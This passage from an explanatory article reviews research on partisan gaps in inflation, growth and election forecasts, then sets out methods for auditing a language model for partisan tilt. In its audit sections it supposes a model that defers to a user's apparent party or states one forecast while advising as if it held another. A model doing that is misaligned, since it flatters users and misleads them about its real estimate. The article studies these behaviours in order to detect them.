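Around elections, the two parties' expectations usually move by similar amounts. Gillitzer and colleagues followed about 820 people through the 2016 election. Compared with independents, Democrats raised their inflation expectations by about 1 point and Republicans lowered theirs by about as much. Wang and colleagues found that the winning side's expected inflation fell by 1.3 points after Biden's victory in 2020 and by 1.4 after Trump's in 2024, but by only 0.4 after Trump's in 2016. In the 2024 panel, Republicans' raw average moved further than Democrats', but DiGiuseppe and colleagues estimated with statistical models that both parties moved by about 5 points, in opposite directions.

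Equal movements can come from unequal beliefs, however. Gillitzer and colleagues point out that when an election result arrives,

change in expected inflation = change in the probability of a Republican win × (expected inflation under the Republican − expected inflation under the Democrat).

Only 9% of Democrats had expected Trump to win in 2016, so the result raised their average probability of a Trump win by about 0.91. Their expected inflation rose by 0.9 points, which implies they thought Trump would bring about 1 point more inflation than Hillary Clinton. Most Republicans already expected Trump to win, so their probability rose by only 0.34. Their expected inflation fell by 1.1 points, which implies they thought it would be more than 3 points lower under Trump. The Republican figure is probably too high, since many who expected Trump to win were not certain of it. When Coibion and colleagues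 asked people directly in 2020, the two parties' answers were much closer, at 3 and 2.5 points.

Between elections, the parties' expectations have looked less alike. Nearly all the change in 2021 and 2022 came from Republicans and independents. But inflation surged under a Democratic president, and the Michigan survey has no comparable surge under a Republican president since it began regularly recording respondents' party in 2017. It is therefore unclear whether Democrats would have reacted as strongly to one.

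The surveys give no good reason to think that either party's supporters are generally more biased. If a model learned equal amounts of both biases, they might cancel out in its forecasts. A partisan tilt would be more likely if one side's writing dominated the training data.

### Why supporters of opposing parties disagree

The simplest explanation is wishful thinking, in which people think an outcome is more likely because they want it. But people might also come to prefer whichever candidate they expect to win. *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* tested both possibilities by surveying uncommitted young voters four times during the last month of the campaign. Preferences shaped later expectations, but not the reverse. This is good evidence that wishes affect election forecasts, though it comes from one group in one campaign. Wishful thinking explains the inflation gap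 less well, because presumably few opposition supporters want higher prices.

Gillitzer and colleagues suggest that partisan expectations come from a mental shortcut. Forecasting inflation is difficult, so people answer an easier question, whether the president is any good, and assume that a good president brings a good economy. This fits the finding that people expected lower inflation, lower unemployment and better business conditions when their party held the presidency. After Trump's victory in 2016, Republicans also lowered their forecasts of petrol prices relative to Democrats, although presidents have little control over them. In Australia, supporters of the governing party also expect lower inflation. The gap was 1.2 points among people who were very unsure about inflation and 0.6 among those who were more certain, which suggests that people rely on the shortcut more when they know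 less about inflation.

Different beliefs about policy could also produce a gap, and one side might be right. Before the 2024 election, many economists warned that Trump's tariffs would raise prices, so Democrats who raised their inflation forecasts may have been following expert advice. Wang and colleagues also found that people who expected to benefit personally from policy changes were more optimistic about the national economy. But policy beliefs don't fully explain the gap. Government spending that lowers unemployment tends to raise inflation, yet people expected their own party to lower both. In Australia, the gap also lasted throughout each government's time in office, long after voters could see what its policies were.

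Supporters of the two parties also get their news from different sources. In the 2020 survey, 50% of Republicans named Fox News as their favourite television news channel, compared with 17% of Democrats. CNN was the favourite of 40% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans. People who followed the election most closely held the most extreme views about who would win. Farhart and Struby (2025), in *Inflation expectations and political polarization*, found a similar pattern before the 2022 midterms. Among people with the most political knowledge, Republicans forecast 2.5 points more inflation than otherwise similar Democrats, but there was no statistically significant gap among those who got every knowledge question wrong. People who follow politics closely probably also write more about it, so the text that models learn from may overrepresent the people who disagree most.

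Even so, giving people the same facts did little to bring their expectations closer. Coibion and colleagues showed randomly chosen respondents nearly identical polls, attributed to Fox, ABC or MSNBC. Independents shifted their expectations toward the polls, but Republicans and Democrats hardly changed theirs, whichever channel was named. Explaining the margin of error had more effect. People who were told that Biden's 12-point lead could be as small as 5 points or as large as 19 moved further toward even odds.

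Partisans may instead read the same news differently. *When News Isn't Just News* (Jeong, Jo and Shim, 2025) used answers to a Michigan survey question about recent changes in business conditions. Among supporters of the president's party, 38% recalled favourable news and 36% unfavourable, compared with 14% and 58% among opponents. Adjusting for whether people had heard good or bad news cut the partisan gap in inflation expectations from 0.58 points to 0.3.

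Bad news raised opponents' inflation expectations but had little effect on supporters', while good news did not widen the gap. Jeong and colleagues argue that if people simply trusted different sources, good and bad news should have had similar effects. Their measure cannot fully rule out that explanation because it combines what people heard with how they judged it. People who already expected a bad economy may also have remembered more bad news. The effect appeared only between elections; around elections, party affected expectations directly, and the news people recalled made little difference.

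Gillitzer and colleagues looked for the same selective reading of news in Australia and did not find it. News about prices moved the expectations of both parties' supporters but did not make them disagree more. Selective reading explains some of the American gap between elections, but it does not look like a universal cause.

The remedy for partisan bias in a language model depends on the cause. If the model was trained on one side's news, searching more widely might make it more balanced. But better search would not fix the problem if the model had learned to excuse bad news under one party's presidents and blame the president for it under the other's.

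### Economists and financial analysts

Models also learn from text written by professionals, who know more than the general public and have careers that depend on their judgment. Several studies have found partisan gaps among professionals too, though these are generally smaller than the public's.

*Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, 2025) linked economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey to their political affiliations. Under Republican presidents, Republican economists predicted GDP growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic economists did. That gap is about 10–15% of average growth, according to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025). Under Democratic presidents, the two groups made similar forecasts. Republicans were also less accurate under Republican presidents,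 which suggests that they were too optimistic rather than that Democrats were too pessimistic. The data run from 1986 to 2023, so a few unusual presidencies could strongly affect the result.

In an earlier draft, Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) described the result as a 0.4-point change in the gap between the two groups when the presidency changed hands. That change could come from bias among Republicans, Democrats or both, so it is important to compare each group's expectations with outcomes.

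Kay and colleagues found no partisan gap in forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. They explain this with a model in which economists combine data with prior beliefs, the views they held before seeing the data. In the standard form of such a model,

forecast = k × data + (1 − k) × prior,

where k is closer to 1 when the data are more reliable. Two economists who see the same data then differ by (1 − k) times the difference between their priors. If their priors are 1 point apart and k is 0.65, their forecasts differ by 0.35 points. If k is 0.95, they differ by only 0.05. GDP data are relatively noisy, so priors matter more. The prior in question seems to be about taxes, because Republican economists became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public debate.

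The same reasoning helps to explain why ordinary people show a large partisan gap on inflation and professionals do not. Inflation data are public, but someone who doesn't follow them has little to rely on except a general impression of the president. Gillitzer and colleagues also found no clear sign that party affected professional forecasts of inflation over the coming year. They tested this indirectly, by checking whether forecasters changed rank, from most to least pessimistic, after elections.

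Partisan differences also affect decisions with money at stake. *Partisan Professionals* (Kempf and Tsoutsoura, 2019) studied 557 analysts at the three main credit rating agencies, which grade how likely companies are to repay their debts. It compared Democrats and Republicans who covered the same company in the same quarter. Each quarter, analysts who did not belong to the president's party lowered ratings by 0.013 of a grade more than those who did, or about a fifth of a grade over a four-year term. Democrats' and Republicans' ratings diverged sharply after the 2016 election. An analyst has little reason to show party loyalty in a company's credit rating, so these differences probably reflect real beliefs.

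In *Forecasting in a Polarized World*, Duchin and Lee (2026) found that stock analysts' earnings forecasts were 9–10% lower, and their errors 12–15% larger, when the analyst and the company's chief executive belonged to different parties. The same analyst was more pessimistic about companies run by members of the other party, and became more pessimistic about a company when it appointed such a chief executive. The party of the previous chief executive made no difference.

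Transcripts of earnings calls suggest that analysts interpret the same information differently depending on their party. Analysts from a different party than the chief executive reacted more strongly to negative remarks about the company and less strongly to negative remarks about the wider economy. Duchin and Lee argue that this can happen even when analysts don't know the executive's party, because analysts' own politics affect how they see the economy.

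Some forecasters may bias their predictions deliberately. *Biased Forecasts and Voting* considers whether professional forecasters distorted their predictions to influence Britain's Brexit referendum. In its theoretical model, a forecaster who favours one side weighs the chance of swaying voters against the value of a reputation for honesty. A language model trained on such forecasts could learn the bias even if it has no aim of influencing voters.

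### Signatures to look for in a language model

A language model has no party membership, so there are no Democratic and Republican groups of respondents to compare. The closest equivalent is to compare one model's errors under presidents of different parties.

A model with a Democratic tilt should be too optimistic about the economy under Democratic presidents, and less optimistic or too pessimistic under Republican ones. Suppose its growth forecasts are too high by 0.5 points under Democrats and by 0.1 under Republicans. The average error, 0.3 points, is general optimism. Each party's error differs from that average by 0.2 points, which is consistent with partisan tilt. Testing the model under only one president could not separate the two. Even if the test covered presidents of both parties, a single unexpected recession could produce the same difference by chance.

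When the presidency changes parties, people change their economic forecasts within weeks of the election, before the new president takes office. A model with a partisan bias should likewise become too optimistic or too pessimistic once it has the election result. A change in its forecasts would not be enough to show bias, because the new president's policies may change the economy. Evidence is also scarce. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the presidency has changed parties only once, in January 2025.

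Partisan differences are larger where politics matters more. After the 2016 election, the inflation expectations of strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved 2.6 points apart, compared with about 2 points for all Democrats and Republicans. Kempf and Tsoutsoura found that the effect of party on credit ratings was 83% larger when Democrats' and Republicans' views of the economy were one standard deviation further apart. Party had no effect on ratings of companies whose fortunes depend little on the wider economy. A language model's partisan bias should likewise be largest on questions that divide the parties and close to zero on those that don't.

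The kind of question a model gets wrong may also hint at where its partisan tilt came from. If its inflation errors reversed when the presidency changed parties, they would resemble those of the general public. If it were too optimistic about growth under Republican presidents but made no similar error on inflation, its errors would look more like those of professional economists.

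## Telling sincere expectations from partisan answers

Expressive responding has two possible explanations. Some people may knowingly misreport their beliefs, since a false survey answer usually has no consequences for them. Others may persuade themselves that a convenient answer is true because, when asked about unemployment, for example, they think of a president they dislike before they think of people who have found jobs.

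Some survey respondents do deliberately misreport their beliefs. After Donald Trump claimed that his 2017 inauguration drew a bigger crowd than Barack Obama's, Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of both. About 15% of Republicans picked the obviously smaller crowd as the larger one, compared with 4% of Democrats. Researchers can't check forecasts against a photograph, so they need other ways to find out whether people mean them.

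### Paying for correct answers

The most common method is to pay a random group of respondents for correct answers and see whether the partisan gap shrinks. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, use a simple model to explain when this should work. A Democrat chooses between two answers, one flattering to each party, and thinks the Democratic answer has a probability p of being correct. If I is the payment for a correct answer and c is the pleasure of supporting the party, the Democrat gives the Democratic answer whenever

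c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

Someone who gives the Democratic answer a 30% chance of being correct needs a c of at least 0.4 to choose it without payment, and at least 0.8 when the payment, I, is 1. Payment therefore makes insincere answers rarer. It has no effect on someone who thinks both answers are equally likely, because either answer gives them the same chance of being paid.

In October 2008, Bullock and colleagues asked 419 Democrats and Republicans factual questions about topics such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush. About half of the participants earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate with each correct answer. Everyone had only 20 seconds per question, which left little time to look up answers. On a scale from 0 for the most Republican answer to 1 for the most Democratic, the parties were 0.118 apart without the prize and 0.053 apart with it, a drop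 of 55%. These results cover only the eight questions that had divided the parties in the first place.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) instead scored each answer +1 if it was wrong in favour of the respondent's party, −1 if it was wrong in favour of the other party, and 0 if it was approximately correct. Both teams also tried asking people to be honest or accurate, and paying them worked no better. Many people may therefore treat a factual question as a request for their opinion unless someone tells them otherwise.

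Across 44 American studies, methods designed to reduce expressive responding shrank the partisan gap by about a quarter on average, from 19% of the answer scale to 14%. Payment shrank it by about a third. It is less clear why, since payment could discourage misreporting or encourage more balanced thinking. Under either explanation, the effect should be larger among people with strong party loyalties, but the pooled data show no clear sign of this. According to the website PoliSciData, Matthew Graham, a political scientist who reviewed this research in 2026, calls for more experiments that isolate why people give partisan answers.

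### Paying people to admit they don't know

People who have no idea which answer is correct lose nothing by giving their party's answer, even when a correct answer pays. Bullock and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in 2012 with 795 Democrats and Republicans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. One group received a flat fee, and another received between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. The last group received the same payments for correct answers but could also choose "don't know", which paid between a fifth and a third as much.

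The partisan gap was 0.145 among people paid a flat fee, 0.058 among those paid for correct answers, and 0.028 among those also paid for answering "don't know". The third group chose "don't know" 48% of the time. Bullock and colleagues conclude that at least half of the gap that remains when people are paid for correct answers comes from people who are aware that they don't know the answer.

That conclusion depends on the scoring, which gave every "don't know" the same score whichever party the respondent supported. This by itself would cut the gap by about 48%. If both parties used the option equally often, the gap among the remaining 52% of answers was 0.028/0.52, or about 0.054, compared with 0.058 in the group without the option. The option removed many partisan guesses, but the people who still answered were about as divided as the group without it.

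### Paying for forecasts

All of those questions already had answers when people were asked them. Payment can also work for forecasts if researchers wait for the outcome, and nobody can look up the answer beforehand. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, offered bets on two predictions connected with Trump's claim that fraud had decided the 2020 election. They also asked people to be honest and ran a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive statement shows how common a belief is without revealing who holds it. Nearly everyone who endorsed the fraud claim seemed to believe it, about half of them confidently.

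In April and May 2025, after the two parties' views of the economy had reversed, Graham recruited more than 2,800 Americans for a similar test. They predicted unreleased figures for GDP growth, unemployment and inflation, and a randomly chosen group could earn $2 for a correct prediction. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports that Republicans' predictions were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats' without the bonus and 0.38 with it. The drop was not statistically significant. When Graham counted only whether people expected conditions to improve, worsen or stay the same, the bonus made no difference.

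The bonus made people try harder. They took longer and were more likely to look for information, but the two parties still reached different conclusions. Participants wrote down their thoughts before answering, and the bonus did not make those thoughts noticeably more balanced. Graham concludes that the gap was mostly genuine, though the experiment cannot rule out a small amount of expressive responding.

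Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about inflation. They surveyed about 1,000 Americans each in September 2024 and March 2025. Roughly half of the second group had also taken part in the first survey. Some respondents were promised a fixed $4 a year later, while others could earn up to $10 if their forecast was accurate. They measured the partisan gap as the area between the two parties' cumulative distributions, which reflects differences across the whole range of answers, not just in the average. Paying for accuracy cut this gap by 75% in the first survey and 66% in the second. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most partisan disagreement about inflation to cheap talk, meaning answers that people give because nothing depends on them.

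Part of the reduction probably came from people taking more care. In March 2025, accuracy pay cut the gap between the parties' average forecasts from 16.5 points to 6.9, but the gap between their medians fell only from 3.2 points to 2.0. Extreme answers affect averages much more than medians. In September 2024, accuracy pay also lowered the average forecast of independents, who have no party to support, from 8.4% to 3.4%. Carelessness doesn't explain the whole reduction, because pay had its largest effect on whichever party was out of power. In March 2025, for example, it affected Democrats much more than Republicans.

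The two experiments asked different questions and paid participants differently, so neither refutes the other. Both found that a partisan gap remained even when people were paid for accurate answers. In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman reviewed the wider research and found limited evidence that people answer insincerely on divisive political matters. Some of the gap in surveys is expressive, but a substantial part seems to be sincere.

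Farhart and Struby (2025), in *Knowledgeable Partisans and Inflation Expectations*, tried to separate the two without payment, using a survey of 1,000 Americans before the 2024 election. If people forecast from what they believe about inflation now and in the long run, then

forecast = w × long-run rate + (1 − w) × r × current rate,

where w is the weight on the long-run rate and r is how strongly inflation persists from one year to the next. Party should have no further effect once these beliefs are known. In practice, accounting for them and for personal circumstances removed about two thirds of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. The remaining third could be expressive responding. The true share could be larger, because people may also give partisan answers about past inflation, even though the official figures are public.

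### Whether people act on their expectations

Someone who sincerely expects good times should be more willing to spend. Chicago Booth's *Trump supporters say they're optimistic. They're not spending* describes research by Mian and co-authors that found little change in Republicans' spending over five presidential election cycles, despite large changes in their optimism. After Trump's 2016 victory, Republicans told Gallup pollsters that they were spending 6% more, but Republicans in the University of Michigan's survey did not think it was a better time to buy large household goods.

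Other researchers disagree. Farhart and Struby cite work by Kamdar and Ray (2023) and by Yi (2025), which found that changes in mood caused by political events do affect spending.

People could be sincere about their expectations even if their spending did not change. Wang and colleagues found that elections change what people expect for the country much more than what they expect for themselves, and household spending depends mostly on people's expectations for themselves. Spending is also a poor test of whether people believe their inflation forecasts, because someone who expects higher prices might buy a car now to avoid them or put off the purchase because money will be tight.

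### What people think others expect

Kamdar, Ray and Ulate (2025), in *We Think That They Think*, asked Americans what inflation they expected and what they thought typical Democrats, Republicans and independents expected. The researchers collected about 3,600 responses in total, in 2023, around the November 2024 election and in April 2025.

People in both parties usually knew which side expected more inflation, but they exaggerated the difference. In April 2025, they thought the gap was more than twice its actual size. They also saw themselves as more moderate than their own party. Their forecasts were much more closely related to what they thought their own side expected than to what they thought the other side expected. In 2023, for each extra percentage point of inflation a Republican expected, they put the typical Republican's forecast 0.75 points higher but the typical Democrat's only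 0.17 points higher.

Just before the 2024 election, Democrats and Republicans each thought the other party expected more inflation. This was probably because each party expected its own candidate to win and knew that the winner's supporters would expect less inflation. The disagreement disappeared when Kamdar and colleagues told people to assume that a particular candidate had won.

In 2023, Kamdar and colleagues also showed some people short news reports from Fox News or the left-leaning channel MSNBC. The reports changed people's own forecasts but not their estimates of what typical Democrats and Republicans expected. People's own beliefs can therefore change separately from their beliefs about what others believe.

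### Adapting the tests for language models

A language model has no party to support and no use for money, so it cannot answer out of party loyalty as a survey respondent might. Its forecasts can still look partisan for at least three reasons. Its best guess may be tilted toward one party. It may defer to the user, adjusting the forecast to suit their apparent politics. Or it may be role-playing, giving the forecast that a particular character would, such as a party spokesperson.

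Auditors have an advantage over survey researchers because they can ask the same model the same question hundreds of times in separate conversations, changing one sentence each time. A person would remember the earlier questions. However, apart from the one that states the user's party, these tests have little track record with language model forecasts.

**Announcing a scoring rule.** The nearest equivalent to payment is to tell the model that its forecast will receive a Brier score. The lack of real money may matter less than it seems, since a simple request worked as well as payment in two experiments with people. But the announcement may change how cautiously the model answers. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to outcomes that favour Democrats and 0.40 to outcomes that favour Republicans, and each happens half the time. Its tilt is +0.10. If the announcement moves every forecast halfway to 0.50,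 the tilt falls to +0.05, although the model has only become more cautious. The auditor should therefore check whether the model's forecasts on non-political questions also moved toward 0.50.

A model can be given a real reward during training, but this cannot test what the model estimated beforehand, because training it on its scores changes the model.

**Allowing abstention.** The auditor can let the model decline to forecast for a fixed score, say 0.21. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), so it should abstain whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.7. In separate conversations, the auditor asks for a forecast on every question. If the tilt appears mainly on questions that the model declines when allowed to, the model may be making partisan guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Counting abstentions as neutral would repeat the scoring problem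 in the "don't know" experiment.

The comparison with people is not valid if post-training has taught the model to avoid political subjects. Such a model might abstain because a question mentions a party, even when it has a good estimate. Comparing its abstentions on political and non-political questions of similar difficulty would help reveal this.

An auditor can compare a model's stated probability with the bets or decisions it makes. For example, the auditor can ask whether to buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, varying the price between conversations. The price at which the model stops buying is its implied probability. A practical decision also works. If a tariff increase would cost a company $100,000 and full insurance against it costs $30,000, buying the insurance pays on average only if the chance of an increase is above 30%. A model that puts the chance at 15% but recommends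 the insurance is either being cautious or not using its stated forecast.

Betting discourages people from giving insincere answers because those answers can cost them money, but a model has no real money at stake, so the bet is just another question. If the model's bet matches its stated probability, that shows only that the model is consistent, since a model with a biased estimate would make the same mistake both times.

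The auditor asks the same question for a user who says they are a Democrat, one who says they are a Republican, and one who mentions no party. One user's party is almost no evidence of who will win an election, so an accurate forecaster should give all three the same answer. If the forecasts for the two partisan users differ, half the difference measures deference. If the midpoint of those two forecasts errs in one party's favor on average over many resolved questions, deference does not explain that tilt.

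The forecast given to a user who mentions no party may not be neutral. The study of opinion audits described earlier suggests that models may infer an auditor's politics and answer accordingly. A model that answers unidentified users as if they were Democrats would appear to lean Democratic in ordinary tests.

An auditor can ask the model for its own forecast, a typical Democrat's and a typical Republican's, each in a separate conversation. The auditor can then use surveys to check whether the model describes the two groups accurately. The model may exaggerate their differences, as people do, if it learned about each party partly from what opponents wrote.

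With people, this test starts from a known party and compares each person's own forecast with what they think their party expects. A model has no known party, so the auditor has to check whether its forecast resembles either party's. If a model forecasts 3.8% inflation and estimates that Democrats expect 4% and Republicans 2%, its forecast resembles the one it attributes to Democrats. But Democrats may be right, so the auditor can tell whether the resemblance is a bias only by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

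### Tilted estimate, deference or role-play

Testing different combinations of the user's party and the model's assigned role can separate the three explanations. The invented figures below are the model's average forecast probabilities of a Republican win, across many races of which Republicans won half. In the last row, the model has instructions to write for a Democratic newsletter, but the user is a Republican who asks for an accurate forecast.

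| Prompt | Tilted estimate | Deference | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| No party or role mentioned | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| User is a Democrat | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| User is a Republican | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Writes for a Democratic newsletter, user is a Republican | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The tilted model makes the same error in every row, and announcing a scoring rule would probably not help, because 0.42 is already its best estimate. The deferential model's answer depends on the user, and the role-playing model's answer depends on its assigned job. Both can give 0.50 in other conditions, so asking for accuracy might lead them to give it here too. Real models may combine all three patterns, in which case their forecasts would fall somewhere in between.

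If an auditor asks a model to answer as a Republican would, a Republican-leaning forecast shows only that the model can follow instructions. Role-play becomes a problem when the user wants an accurate forecast and the model stays in character.

Asking a model to explain its forecast is a weaker test than asking it to advise on a decision that depends on the forecast. Graham could compare people's written thoughts with and without a bonus, but the earlier evidence on reasoning suggests that a model's written reasoning may have little influence on its answer. Suppose a model tells a Republican user that the Republican candidate has a 58% chance of winning, then advises that user on a business decision as if the chance were 50%. That would be the closest equivalent to a survey respondent who gives an answer that favors their party without believing it.

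## How to test a forecaster for partisan tilt

To test a model for partisan tilt, an auditor collects forecasting questions, records which party each event would favour, waits for the outcomes, and checks whether the errors lean toward one party more than chance would explain. The statistics are standard, and the main difficulty is finding enough independent questions and choosing them fairly.

### Choosing and coding the questions

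The auditor starts with a written rule for selecting questions, such as including every question on US politics or the US economy that opens on three named forecasting sites in a given year. Coders who haven't seen the model's forecasts then give each question a value, s, which is +1 if the event would favour the Democrats, −1 if it would favour the Republicans, and 0 if neither.

For each event, coders can record separately which party considers it more likely and which party would welcome it more, so that the auditor can run the analysis with each label.

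| Event | s, by who expects it more | s, by who welcomes it more |
|---|---|---|
| The Democrat wins a Senate race | +1 | +1 |
| A recession begins under a Republican president | +1 | 0 |
| Congress extends a popular Republican tax cut | 0 | −1 |
| A new volcano erupts in Iceland | 0 | 0 |

Under a Democratic president, the recession would become −1 in the middle column, so coders also have to know who will be in office.

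Coders should come from both parties. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), a study of the crowdsourced fact-checking system on the social network X, cites earlier findings that people judge the same biased content differently depending on their own party. It also cites evidence that a few laypeople, drawn evenly from both sides, can judge disputed political stories about as well as professionals. A simple rule is to keep a question only if most Democratic coders and most Republican coders independently gave it the same value. Questions on which they disagree should be dropped rather than coded 0, because a question that the parties read differently is not neutral.

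Existing benchmarks contain few suitable questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reproduces a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which only 335 were about politics and governance. More than half were about security and defence, and nearly all of those came from a database of armed conflicts.

### The tilt regression

Once the questions resolve, the auditor calculates each signed error, e = p − o, and fits the line

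e = a + b × s + noise.

The intercept, a, is the yes bias, and the slope, b, is the partisan tilt. If every question favours one party or the other, b is half the difference between the mean error on questions that favour Democrats and the mean error on questions that favour Republicans, and a is the midpoint of those two means.

Without the intercept, a yes bias can look like a tilt. Suppose 60% of the questions favour Democrats and 40% favour Republicans, and the model has no tilt but overestimates every event's probability by 0.10. The average of s × e is then 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.02, which looks like a small tilt toward the Democrats. The regression gives a = 0.10 and b = 0 because the mean error is 0.10 for both groups.

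The test has to allow the intercept to be positive or negative. Spiro's three models gave events too high a probability, but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a study of almost 38,000 question variations in which models leaned toward answering "no" in English. The models in that study were classifying legal texts rather than forecasting, but the result shows that the direction of the bias can depend on the task.

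Neutral questions need their own intercept. If a model has a yes bias of 0.10 on 100 political questions, split 60 to 40 as before, and none on 100 neutral questions, fitting a single line to all 200 questions gives a false tilt of about 0.01. With a separate intercept, the neutral questions no longer affect b. They are still useful as a control, for example to check whether a prompt change has made the model more cautious about everything.

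### How many questions the test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. The version for a single model's tilt, with equal numbers of questions favouring each party, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

Here δ is the smallest tilt the auditor wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the signed errors. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a tilt of size δ.

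For a tilt of 0.03 and a spread of 0.4, n is 7.84 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or about 1,400 questions. A spread of 0.4 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.16, because σ² is close to the Brier score when the average error is small. A forecaster as accurate as the superforecasters on ForecastBench, who scored 0.081, would need only about 700 questions to detect the same tilt. With a spread of 0.4, detecting a tilt of 0.05 would take about 500 questions, and detecting a tilt of 0.10 would take 125. Splitting the questions 60–40 instead of evenly raises the number needed by only 4%.

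These figures assume that the questions are independent. Races on the same election night are not, because one national swing affects them all. If questions come in groups of m, and the errors within a group have a correlation of ρ once each is multiplied by s, the number needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

For groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the test needs about 4,000 questions in about 200 separate groups. Asking about Democratic wins in some races and Republican wins in others doesn't reduce the correlation. An unexpected swing to the Democrats makes forecasts of Democratic wins too low and forecasts of Republican wins too high, and both count as errors toward the Republicans.

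Treating related answers as independent can make a result look far more certain than it is. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the usual one, equivalent to having about a ninth as many questions. Khandoga and colleagues collected forecasts on about eight dates for each of 65 prediction markets on the control of Ukrainian territory, but counted each market only once. The correlation within markets ranged from 0.008 for one model to 0.141 for another.

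*LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) simulates elections state by state, partly because this gives 102 data points instead of 2. But results from different states in the same election are not independent, so they provide less evidence than 102 independent results would.

Repeated answers to the same question also shouldn't be counted as separate questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, warns that treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. Averaging repeated answers reduces random variation in the model's forecasts, but most of the spread comes from the outcomes. If the model's answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, that contributes 0.01 of the total variance of 0.16, so even unlimited repetition would reduce the number of questions needed by only about 6%. Miller advises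 against reducing the variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this can also change the average answer.

An auditor who tests 20 unbiased models at the 5% level should expect about one to look tilted. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold that accounts for every comparison, including unreported ones.

### Measuring against a market price

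An auditor can test for tilt faster by replacing the outcome, o, with the prediction market price, c, so that the regression uses p − c instead of p − o. Outcomes are always 0 or 1, while prices usually fall in between, so p − c varies much less. If its standard deviation is 0.1, detecting a tilt of 0.03 takes about 90 independent questions instead of 1,400, and the auditor doesn't have to wait for the events.

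The test finds only tilt relative to the market, because

p − o = (p − c) + (c − o).

The model's tilt is its tilt relative to the market plus the market's tilt. If the market leans Republican by 0.04 and the model leans Democratic by 0.03 relative to the market, the model actually leans Republican by 0.01.

Khandoga and colleagues had to compare the models with market prices because only three of the 65 territorial markets resolved yes, too few for a useful test against outcomes. The prices overestimated Russian captures by 3.5 percentage points. Models given no news averaged another 2 points above the market, which implies an overestimate of roughly 5.5 points.

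The model's input must not include the market price, because a model that copied the price would show no tilt. Related questions remain a problem, because one mistaken assumption about a campaign can affect the model's forecasts for every race.

### Mirrored pairs

An auditor can remove yes bias by asking about each race twice in separate conversations, once as "Will the Democrat win?" and once as "Will the Republican win?" If one of them must win, the two probabilities should add up to 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that puts each party's chance of winning the presidency at 60%.

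If the two answers are D and R, then

yes bias = (D + R − 1) / 2

corrected chance of a Democratic win = (D + 1 − R) / 2.

| Democrat wins | Republican wins | Sum | Yes bias | Corrected chance of a Democratic win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | +0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | +0.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.65 |

If Democrats win half of all such races, a model with the top row's answers has no partisan tilt, even though those answers contradict each other. A model with the bottom row's answers is consistent but has a tilt of 0.15. The sum of the two answers therefore shows yes bias, but measuring tilt still requires the election results. Each pair counts as one question in the power calculation because both answers depend on the same result.

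Small mismatches are normal, since a model's answers vary from one conversation to the next. When two forecasts should total 100%, Paleka and colleagues measure the mismatch as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against both. They tolerate any mismatch smaller than the one produced by forecasts of 50% and 60%. Their measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, so forecasts of 89% and 1%, which are also ten points off, produce a mismatch more than five times as large.

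The two questions are not exact opposites if an independent could win. Asking "Will the Democrat fail to win?" avoids this problem, though a model may handle negative wording less well. Khandoga and colleagues similarly asked whether Russia would fail to capture a city, and concluded that the wording did not explain the models' lean toward predicting that Russia would capture it.

### Swapped party labels

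Another test changes a candidate's party and nothing else. For example, a fictional candidate in an evenly divided state might lead the polls by two points with four weeks to go. If the model gives this candidate a 70% chance as a Democrat and 64% as a Republican, half the difference is 0.03, on the same scale as b. The test doesn't require election results, and an auditor can repeat it with thousands of invented races in a day.

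A difference in forecasts does not prove bias, because party labels carry real information. If polls had understated Republican support in several recent elections, an accurate forecaster would give a Republican with a two-point lead a better chance than a Democrat with the same lead. To interpret the result, the auditor needs to estimate from real election data how much difference the label should make.

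Swapping labels in real races is even less reliable. The model may recognise the candidates and detect that the labels are false. In a question about the economy, changing the president's party also changes which policies a forecaster should expect. Invented races avoid these problems, but they don't test how the model finds and evaluates news, which may be where a tilt arises.

The method has little track record with forecasts. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares model-generated votes with real parliamentary votes to assess "political entity bias". This comparison is closer to measuring opinion slant than forecasting bias.

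### Forecasts conditional on who governs

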